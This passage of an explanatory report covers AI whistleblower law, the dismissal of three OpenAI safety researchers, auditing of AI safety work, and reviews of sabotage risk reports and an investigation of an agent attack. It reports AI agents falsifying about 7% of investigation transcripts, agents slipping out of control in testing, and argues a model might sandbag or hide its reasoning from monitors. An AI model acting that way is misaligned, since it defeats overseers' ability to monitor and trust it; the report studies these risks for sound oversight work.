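| Reports to a regulator | Less, because the law overrides the contract for protected reports | Safety staff: catastrophic dangers and breaches of the state's AI law. All employees: suspected breaches of law | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Tells the press or the public | Any non-public information | None under the state's AI law | Only in limited circumstances |

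The law protects a safety employee better when she reports a concern to a state official, who may know little about AI, than when she reports it to an outside expert her employer invited in.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had worked on ways to keep AI models under human control and dealt with people outside the company.

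Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. He was also METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, documents that explain why a company believes a model is safe. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing.

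The fullest account of what happened is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to use these designs. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

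By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Greenblatt was also connected to OpenAI through METR, which had hired him as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's managers were arguing about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Korbak says he talked with Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

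On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told employees that it was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

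### What each side says

The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons and put none of them in writing. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done or when. In a post that The Indian Express reproduces, he says he believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

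Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. According to the researchers' letter, when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They presumably mean without permission, since METR was examining internal records and Korbak's job was to help METR. They also deny being the source for The Information's article, as does Greenblatt.

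OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi). On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three published the letter the next day. On 9 October, OpenAI responded publicly that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

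OpenAI has also said that more happened than the letter describes. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. OpenAI may object to how Wang used what she read, but it hasn't said so publicly, and Wang says she shared none of it.

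In these accounts, OpenAI does not say what the information was, who received it or which policies the three broke. Rumours of a memo to the board have circulated inside the company, but the researchers say nobody raised it with them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, although it and Redwood have said they take confidentiality seriously.

The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether a deleted message contained a secret.

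The timing and the vague explanations somewhat support the researchers' suspicion that the stated reasons were a pretext. But hundreds of their colleagues signed the petition for pacing, so it is very unlikely that OpenAI fired Wang for signing it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has also since agreed to let Apollo investigate whether people could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its controls. That is close to what Korbak and Balesni worked on, which suggests that OpenAI had not forbidden the subject. None of this shows why OpenAI fired these three people. They could have broken a rule in good faith, or OpenAI could have tolerated the subject and still punished particular critics.

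OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what information the company thought they had leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Both he and Balesni say the documents they gave outsiders contained nothing secret. An employee who removes secrets from a document relies on her own judgment of what is secret, and her employer may disagree.

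### What happened afterwards

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the assessment they agreed on in November is narrower than METR had proposed.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

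The letter from Congress also shows that outsiders can miss safety warnings when they hear only from the company. Citing *The New York Times*, it says that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in August when it answered an earlier letter from one of the same lawmakers.

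Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Their fear would be natural even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The safest thing for them is to say less to everyone. OpenAI could reassure them by describing the kind of conduct it punished, without revealing any secrets.

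### The company's case for secrecy

OpenAI has good reasons to fear leaks. Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging the company's sensitive meetings. The design of a model is also unusually easy to steal, because an employee can explain a useful design idea in a conversation, while stealing the model itself requires copying an enormous file. A competitor who hears that the idea works can skip months of failed experiments.

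Leaks can harm safety as well as profits. Pachocki feared that companies might race to build models nobody can monitor, and a report that a rival is already building them could start that race. The researchers wrote in their letter that the article about Astra, which came from a leak, undermined their own attempt to get companies to limit such designs. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's November assessment on similar grounds.

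An individual employee is also badly placed to judge what is safe to reveal. Ten people might each give an evaluator one harmless detail, and together the details might describe the model's design. A security team can see that pattern, but an employee who knows only about her own conversation can't. Outsiders also change jobs, as Greenblatt did when METR hired him. That move wasn't improper, but a company that trusts an organisation with a secret can't assume that everyone who learned it will stay there.

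Still, an evaluator may need the information that a company keeps secret. Channel NewsAsia reports that a person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a model's design partly determines whether anyone can read its reasoning. An evaluator who isn't allowed to discuss the design can report that the reasoning has become harder to read, but may not be able to find out why or whether the next model will be worse.

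The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why OpenAI would fire people without giving them a written reason. It could have named the policy and the date of each breach without repeating the information it wanted to protect.

### A rule for the point of contact

OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear. The researchers say the company was still working out its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it took place. Both accounts could be right if the general policy was clear but nobody had written down how it applied to METR.

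Greenblatt's different roles show why permission to talk to a person or an organisation isn't enough. A message to him about the attack logs would have been part of METR's investigation, but one about the proposal to avoid unreadable designs would have needed the separate permission that Balesni says he had. If someone had complained to him that METR was getting too little access, one manager might have considered it honest and another disloyal.

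A page of instructions, agreed before the first conversation, could have settled most of this:

- The contact may answer any question about the incident and show the evaluator an agreed set of records, without asking permission each time.
- The contact may not discuss a short list of named secrets. If the evaluator needs one of them, a named manager decides in writing within one working day.
- The contact uses a messaging system that the company has approved and that keeps every message until an agreed date after the final report.
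- The contact may tell the evaluator that she disagrees with the company about access.
- The company won't punish an honest answer that follows these rules. If it alleges a breach, it tells her in writing which rule she broke, and someone outside her reporting line hears her reply.

The rule on messages would have mattered most. Disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a "basic security best practice", protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could clear an employee of leaking. If the contact's messages had stayed on an approved system, OpenAI could have checked them without asking to see anyone's personal phone, and Korbak could have pointed to them in his defence.

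The same system would be a poor place for an employee to raise a private concern, because her managers could read it. She needs another route, such as the private staff interviews METR has proposed. A company can reasonably keep a record of what its official contact tells an evaluator while leaving other employees free to talk unobserved.

Anthropic's instructions to its staff come closest to such a rule. According to Hindustan Times, the company told employees to share information with METR's embedded team except in named categories such as model architecture. An Anthropic researcher may therefore describe a failed safety test but not the design of the model that failed it. This limit is clear, but it would also prevent her from discussing some of what worried Korbak and Balesni most.

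No rule for evaluators' contacts would have settled Wang's case, which was about access to an executive's inbox. OpenAI could have settled it just by removing her access when she asked.

### California's protection for safety staff

When a company's own rules don't protect an employee, she has to rely on the law. The most specific protection for AI safety staff in the United States is in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for making a protected report, or from using a contract or policy to stop her from making one.

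A covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. All three researchers OpenAI dismissed would probably have qualified. But an engineer who runs the company's data centres and notices a model copying itself probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor or an employee of an outside evaluator. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected breaches of the law, but it doesn't help them if the danger is legal, and many dangers from AI still are.

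The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who expects a model to cause a cyberattack that does $300 million in damage but injures nobody would not meet the second condition.

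Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include external auditors, so if Korbak had told METR about a danger to thousands of people, SB 53 would not have protected that conversation.

The law might still help the three if they are right about why OpenAI fired them, because it covers warnings made inside the company. Korbak and Balesni say they had raised concerns internally about new model designs. They would have to persuade a court that the danger was specific and substantial, which could be hard if they were worried that future models would generally be more difficult to monitor. They would also have to show that their warnings probably contributed to the dismissals. If they did, OpenAI could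 no longer rely on an unexplained reference to sensitive information. It would have to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The developer has to update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share it with the accused.

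Anonymous reports that reach the directors through quarterly briefings give staff a useful way around a manager who ignores bad news, but they can arrive too late. A report filed the day after one briefing might not reach the directors for almost three months, and the model could easily go on sale before then. It is also hard to stay anonymous when only a few people have seen a test result.

The attorney general may be the more promising recipient. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more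 than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims, but if the state is having this much trouble getting information from OpenAI, it has good reason to want to hear from the company's employees, and SB 53 lets safety staff talk to it.

An employee who plans to tell outsiders about a safety concern should probably see a lawyer first. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, though SB 53 may still protect her from being fired for making one.

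### Europe and Washington

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. An employee may report to the authorities without telling her employer first. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has offered an anonymous channel for reports about AI. If an employer dismisses someone after she makes a report, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

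Unlike SB 53, the directive also sometimes protects employees who go public. An employee may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public immediately if she has good reason to think that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with the problem.

European law is weaker in another respect, because it protects only reports of rule-breaking, while California also protects reports of serious dangers that break no rule. The directive does count conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach, which could help when a company follows the AI Act's wording but ignores its aim. The larger problem is that most of the people who test the leading models work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco whose American employer fires her probably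 can't rely on European employment protections, even if the model is sold in Paris.

The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, and it lets them appoint an outside party, such as an auditor, to run it. A developer could appoint its embedded evaluator. An employee covered by the directive who told the evaluator about a breach of the AI Act, even without being asked, would then be making a protected internal report. The evaluator would need enough staff to follow up complaints, and the company could no longer insist on hearing about each conversation.

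The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The push for one grew largely out of OpenAI's old employment contracts. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Altman about clauses that could strip departing employees of all their vested shares if they ever criticised the company. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would stop enforcing them. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, according to Whistleblower Network News. In August 2024, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman to show that employees could take concerns to federal regulators without penalty, as Press Herald (2024) reported.

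In May 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The protection would cover reports made to regulators, to Congress or within the company. The bill does not appear to have become law. It would close the gap for contractors and extend protection beyond California, but as introduced it wouldn't protect someone who talks to a private auditor.

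### Why securities law limits rewards for auditors

California's SB 53 gives special protection to safety staff, whose job is to find problems, and leaves out most of their colleagues. The SEC's federal whistleblower programme takes nearly the opposite approach, since it is open to most employees but restricts what it pays internal auditors and compliance staff.

When a whistleblower's report leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. But under its Rule 21F-4, people whose main duties are compliance or internal audit generally can't claim a reward for what they learned through that work.

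The rule limits internal auditors' rewards because companies already pay them to find violations and get them fixed. An auditor who could earn $6 million by reporting a fraud to the SEC would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it at work, and perhaps to let it grow. Managers would also stop showing her their records if they thought she might profit from what was in them. The law still protects an auditor from retaliation for reporting to the SEC.

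The SEC recognised that some companies would ignore their auditors, so it made exceptions. An auditor can claim a reward if she reasonably believes a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. She can also claim one if at least 120 days have passed since she reported the problem internally. In 2014, the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had failed to act on an internal report.

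SB 53 avoids this problem because it offers no rewards. A safety researcher gains nothing by hiding a dangerous result from her manager and taking it to the attorney general, so California didn't need to exclude the people who know most. If lawmakers later decide that protection isn't enough and add rewards, they will face the SEC's problem. But they shouldn't copy the SEC's 120-day wait, because major model releases are typically only about 110 days apart. A safety researcher could reasonably qualify for a reward two weeks after telling the board, or as soon as the company sets a release date without dealing with her report.

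## How far outside auditors can rely on internal work

An employee's tip may lead an outside auditor to one hidden problem, but the auditor still has to decide how much of the company's other safety work to trust. When auditors use an internal team's work as evidence in place of their own tests, they call it reliance. Some reliance is unavoidable because no outsider could repeat everything a developer's safety staff do.

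Cost is one reason for outside auditors to rely on internal work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that a limited audit of one AI system might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that continuous oversight of a whole company could cost several million dollars a year. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know auditing well but stand to gain if companies commission more audits.

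Skill and time are also scarce. A safety team may spend months learning where a model misbehaves and building tools to provoke it, while an outsider has to learn the tools and test the model in a few weeks. Fear of leaks is another limit. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

### How financial auditors decide

Accountants have had written rules on relying on internal auditors' work for more than twenty years. A large company's internal auditors may already have checked thousands of payments before an external auditor arrives, and checking them all again would waste money. The international rules are in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose auditing standards many countries use.

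Under ISA 610, the external auditor first asks three questions about the internal team:

- Do its place in the company and the company's policies let it report objectively?
- Is it competent?
- Does it work systematically, with quality control?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, she can't use the team's work. If all three are yes, she decides how much to use. She should do more of the work herself where the risk of a serious error is high or the work involves a lot of judgment. She might accept the internal team's count of the boxes in a warehouse, but check much more closely its opinion on whether customers will repay their loans. She also has to redo some of the work she uses, and she remains solely responsible for her own opinion, even if the internal team was wrong.

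The American standard, AS 2605, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies. It requires the external auditor to assess the internal team's competence and objectivity, then judge the quality of the particular work she wants to use. She tests some of that work by re-examining the same items or by examining similar items that the internal team did not choose. She may also ask internal auditors to help her directly, under her supervision.

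AS 2605 is dated. The PCAOB adopted it as an interim standard in 2003, and the IIA has asked for a revision because internal auditors have since replaced the professional standards it relies on. But its basic procedure is sensible, and AI evaluators could borrow most of it.

The first question is awkward to borrow because both standards concern internal auditors, and an AI safety team that works for the head of research would fail a strict test of objectivity. An outside auditor could still read the team's results, but she would have to treat them as management's claims and test them. One practical advantage of an internal audit team under the board is that the outside auditor could more reasonably rely on its checks of the safety staff.

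### The same steps for a model evaluation

Suppose a safety team gives a new model 200 hacking tasks and reports that the model solved 12 of them, or 6%. The company says this is well below the score that would require stronger safeguards.

An external auditor would first assess the testers' objectivity by finding out who appoints them, whether they own shares in the company, and who can change their report.

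The internal team's competence is harder to judge. A model may score badly on a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it poor instructions and too little time. Auditors could give the team a model with a deliberately hidden ability, without saying what it is, and see whether they find it. This would be a better check than the testers' qualifications, which won't settle the question.

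To judge an internal team's testing method, an outside auditor would ask whether the team set the passing score and the number of attempts before it saw any results. She would want records of every run, including those the team threw away. She would also have to confirm that the company tested the same model it plans to sell, with the same tools and safeguards.

Then she would redo a random sample, because she can detect a scoring problem without repeating all 200 attempts. Suppose the team's scoring software wrongly marked ten successful attempts as failures, so the true score is 11%. If the auditor rereads 20 attempts, she has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the ten errors. If she rereads 60, the chance rises to about 97%.

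An outside auditor can't learn what the model could have done with better instructions by rereading the records or rerunning the same tests in the same way. If the team always stopped the model after ten minutes, an exact rerun will stop it after ten minutes too. Some of the auditor's sample should therefore be new tasks, or old ones with more time or other resources.

An outside auditor can rely on the team's score more than on its conclusion, because whether the model solved a task is usually a matter of fact. Deciding whether a score of 6% means the model is safe to release requires judgments about attackers, safeguards and what the tests left out, and a company under pressure is most likely to make mistakes in those judgments.

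### What a clean report is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the safety team's candour. Before testing, a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. The team detects 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm.

Imagine 1,000 such models. There are 200 with a flaw and 800 without one. The team finds 160 of the flaws and misses 40. If it hides nothing, it issues a clean report for the 800 sound models and for the 40 whose flaws it missed. The chance that a model with a clean report has a flaw is:

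40 / (800 + 40) = 4.8%

Now suppose that the team, or a manager who edits its reports, hides half of what it finds. Another 80 flawed models get clean reports, which makes 120 in all:

120 / (800 + 120) = 13%

The reports look the same as before, but the chance of a serious flaw despite a clean report has nearly tripled. If the team hid everything it found, a clean report would give auditors no information, and the chance would go back to 20%.

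An outside auditor then retests the models that received clean reports. Her tests catch half of the remaining flaws, so she finds 60 and misses 60. Among the models in which she finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is:

60 / (800 + 60) = 7%

The retest is clearly worth having, but it still leaves outsiders worse off than an honest internal report with no retest. If the team hid nothing and the auditor still caught half of the remaining flaws, only 20 flawed models would pass, and the chance that a passing model is flawed would fall to 20 / 820, or 2.4%. Spending money on outside tests makes much less sense if the company neglects the rules that let its own testers speak freely.

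The calculation also assumes that the auditor is equally good at catching flaws the team hid and flaws it missed. If she only repeats the team's tests, she may catch all 80 hidden flaws and none of the 40 missed ones. That would bring the chance back to 4.8%, but she would need different tests to lower it further.

Tests sometimes raise false alarms, which makes it harder to recognise when testers are hiding a real problem by calling it a fluke. The auditor therefore needs to see the results that testers dismissed, and their reasons, as well as the final report.

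### Four levels of assurance

Most readers of an audit don't know how much of it depends on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. At the lowest level, auditors accept most of what the company says about itself. At the highest, they assume the company might be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they can catch | What they may miss |
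|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, its chain of thought, some documents and written company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled testing; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
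| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, any relevant employee or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

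An auditor at AAL-1 can put her own questions to the model and switch off the filters that block dangerous answers. For the hacking test, she could run her own tasks but would have to rely largely on the company's account of how it ran the original 200. At AAL-2, she reproduces a sample of the original tasks and reads the records of the release decision. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which she does what ISA 610 would require of a financial auditor.

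At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything that concerns them and watch managers make major decisions. Someone other than the developer must pay them. At AAL-4, several teams check the same company independently of one another, and they also attack their own monitoring equipment to see whether it can be fooled. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

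"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It says AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment begins soon. METR's current embedded programme at Anthropic has much of the access that AAL-2 requires, while Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to AAL-1 in length.

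A higher level also covers more of the company. An accurate audit of one model can still give a badly wrong picture of the developer, because the riskiest system may be an internal version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. An audit can also go out of date if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool the following week. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

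The levels are useful, but a single number can obscure whether an auditor saw extremely sensitive records for two days or ordinary ones for two years. Publishing the time, access and methods separately, then giving the level as a summary, would be clearer. Even AAL-2 gives little protection against the team in the example that hides half its findings, if the team hides them carefully and does so in its records too. Brundage and colleagues state that the lower two levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud.

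### Two reviewers of one risk report

Anthropic's risk reports show how internal and external reviewers can work on the same evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed it externally.

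For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the complete report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. It interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. METR's review includes the checklist but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish.

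METR chose its follow-up questions well. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, whether training might have taught the model to write more innocent-looking reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. The last question gives a company a reason to deal with complaints before the audit, although the auditor still has to trust the answer.

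Anthropic's case depended on three claims about Opus 4. METR agreed with the first, that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, and had its own evidence on this because it had previously measured the length of task that Claude models could complete. METR mostly agreed with the other two, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

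The main dispute was about reasoning that Opus 4 never writes down. Anthropic argued that a model pursuing a bad aim in a complex task would reveal that aim. METR replied that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad aims almost instinctively, without writing them out, and that the tests in the report might not detect this. METR thought this was unlikely and still judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be low.

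Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a model would gain anything by pretending to be weak. Anthropic thought it usually wouldn't, because the company would use a weaker model less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR pointed out that a model might prefer to mislead researchers now and wait for a better opportunity. METR's argument seems stronger, since a model that wants to avoid attention has an obvious reason not to look dangerous.

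Bowman and colleagues report that the internal reviewers also endorsed Anthropic's risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. This agreement is reassuring, but the two opinions weren't independent, because METR had read a draft of the internal review and both teams depended heavily on Anthropic's records. METR was better placed to spot mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning than to uncover findings that Anthropic had kept from everyone.

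The reviews changed the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. METR added some issues along the way and Anthropic resolved others in conversation, so the difference isn't an exact count of fixes. At METR's request, Anthropic also added a summary of some information it had removed about the differences between models. METR considered the removals reasonable overall.

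Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the two review teams led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers. The process also supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They did not accept every criticism, and they published before settling all the disagreements because they thought the subject was too urgent to wait.

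METR repeated the exercise in 2026 with a clearer public record. It reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the February version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It reached the same overall verdict on the evidence in the March version. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed.

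In May, METR did the same for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research. Publishing both the earlier and later reviews is good practice because readers can see what was wrong before the company had a chance to fix it. But METR published both pairs before Anthropic had updated its own public reports, so readers could not yet check that the public text matched what METR had seen. METR said it expected the text to match, and promised another review if a change affected its opinion.

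### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation was a harder test of how far outsiders can rely on internal work, because they were examining something that had already gone wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, which had brought in Greenblatt from Redwood Research.

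OpenAI originally invited the outside reviewers for two days, but they made three two-day visits, on 30–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August, and wrote and revised their report between visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review, one of which OpenAI had added, about the behaviour of the AI agents between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident.

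The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI supplied the records they asked for, so they had to find out whether the selection was fair. During the first visit they received about 80 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought, and later about 200 more. About 1.2 million entries from a place where the agents had exchanged messages and files arrived late on the last day.

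On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

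A few days earlier, the investigators had offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader records and publishing with a clear warning about the gaps. OpenAI chose the warning because collecting everything would take much longer. After the second draft, it reversed its decision and supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, selected by a simple search. The investigators repeated their check on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

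Only on their third visit, with additional records, did the auditors discover that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was in a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The AI systems under investigation had altered some of the evidence, much as financial auditors worry that employees will forge records.

An honest company can still mislead an auditor by how it selects the first batch of records. OpenAI had searched for signs of intrusion, which was a reasonable way to find the most alarming transcripts but a poor way to learn what most of the agents were doing. An auditor should therefore test whether the records are complete before drawing conclusions from them, a check that took little effort in this case and changed the investigation.

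The investigators also depended on people inside OpenAI. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had compiled the records. An OpenAI researcher helped them check that nearly 19 million other entries were not messages between agents. This resembles the direct help that AS 2605 allows, except that a financial auditor would supervise such help under professional rules. The investigators praised the researchers as forthcoming, although OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact.

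The outside auditors could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody, including OpenAI's own researchers, could check an explanation by running the model again.

The three investigators could not have read all the material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the records, sort messages and write summaries. It produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to defer substantially to the model.

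GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make bad behaviour look better than it was. The investigators did not catch it lying, but admitted that they might not have noticed if it had. Using another company's model would have reduced this problem, but would have meant giving that model some of OpenAI's most sensitive records.

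METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they estimated was worth about $400,000, and raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The computing alone for this six-day investigation of one incident was worth about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might cost. A nonprofit that had to buy it might well have done a smaller investigation.

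OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

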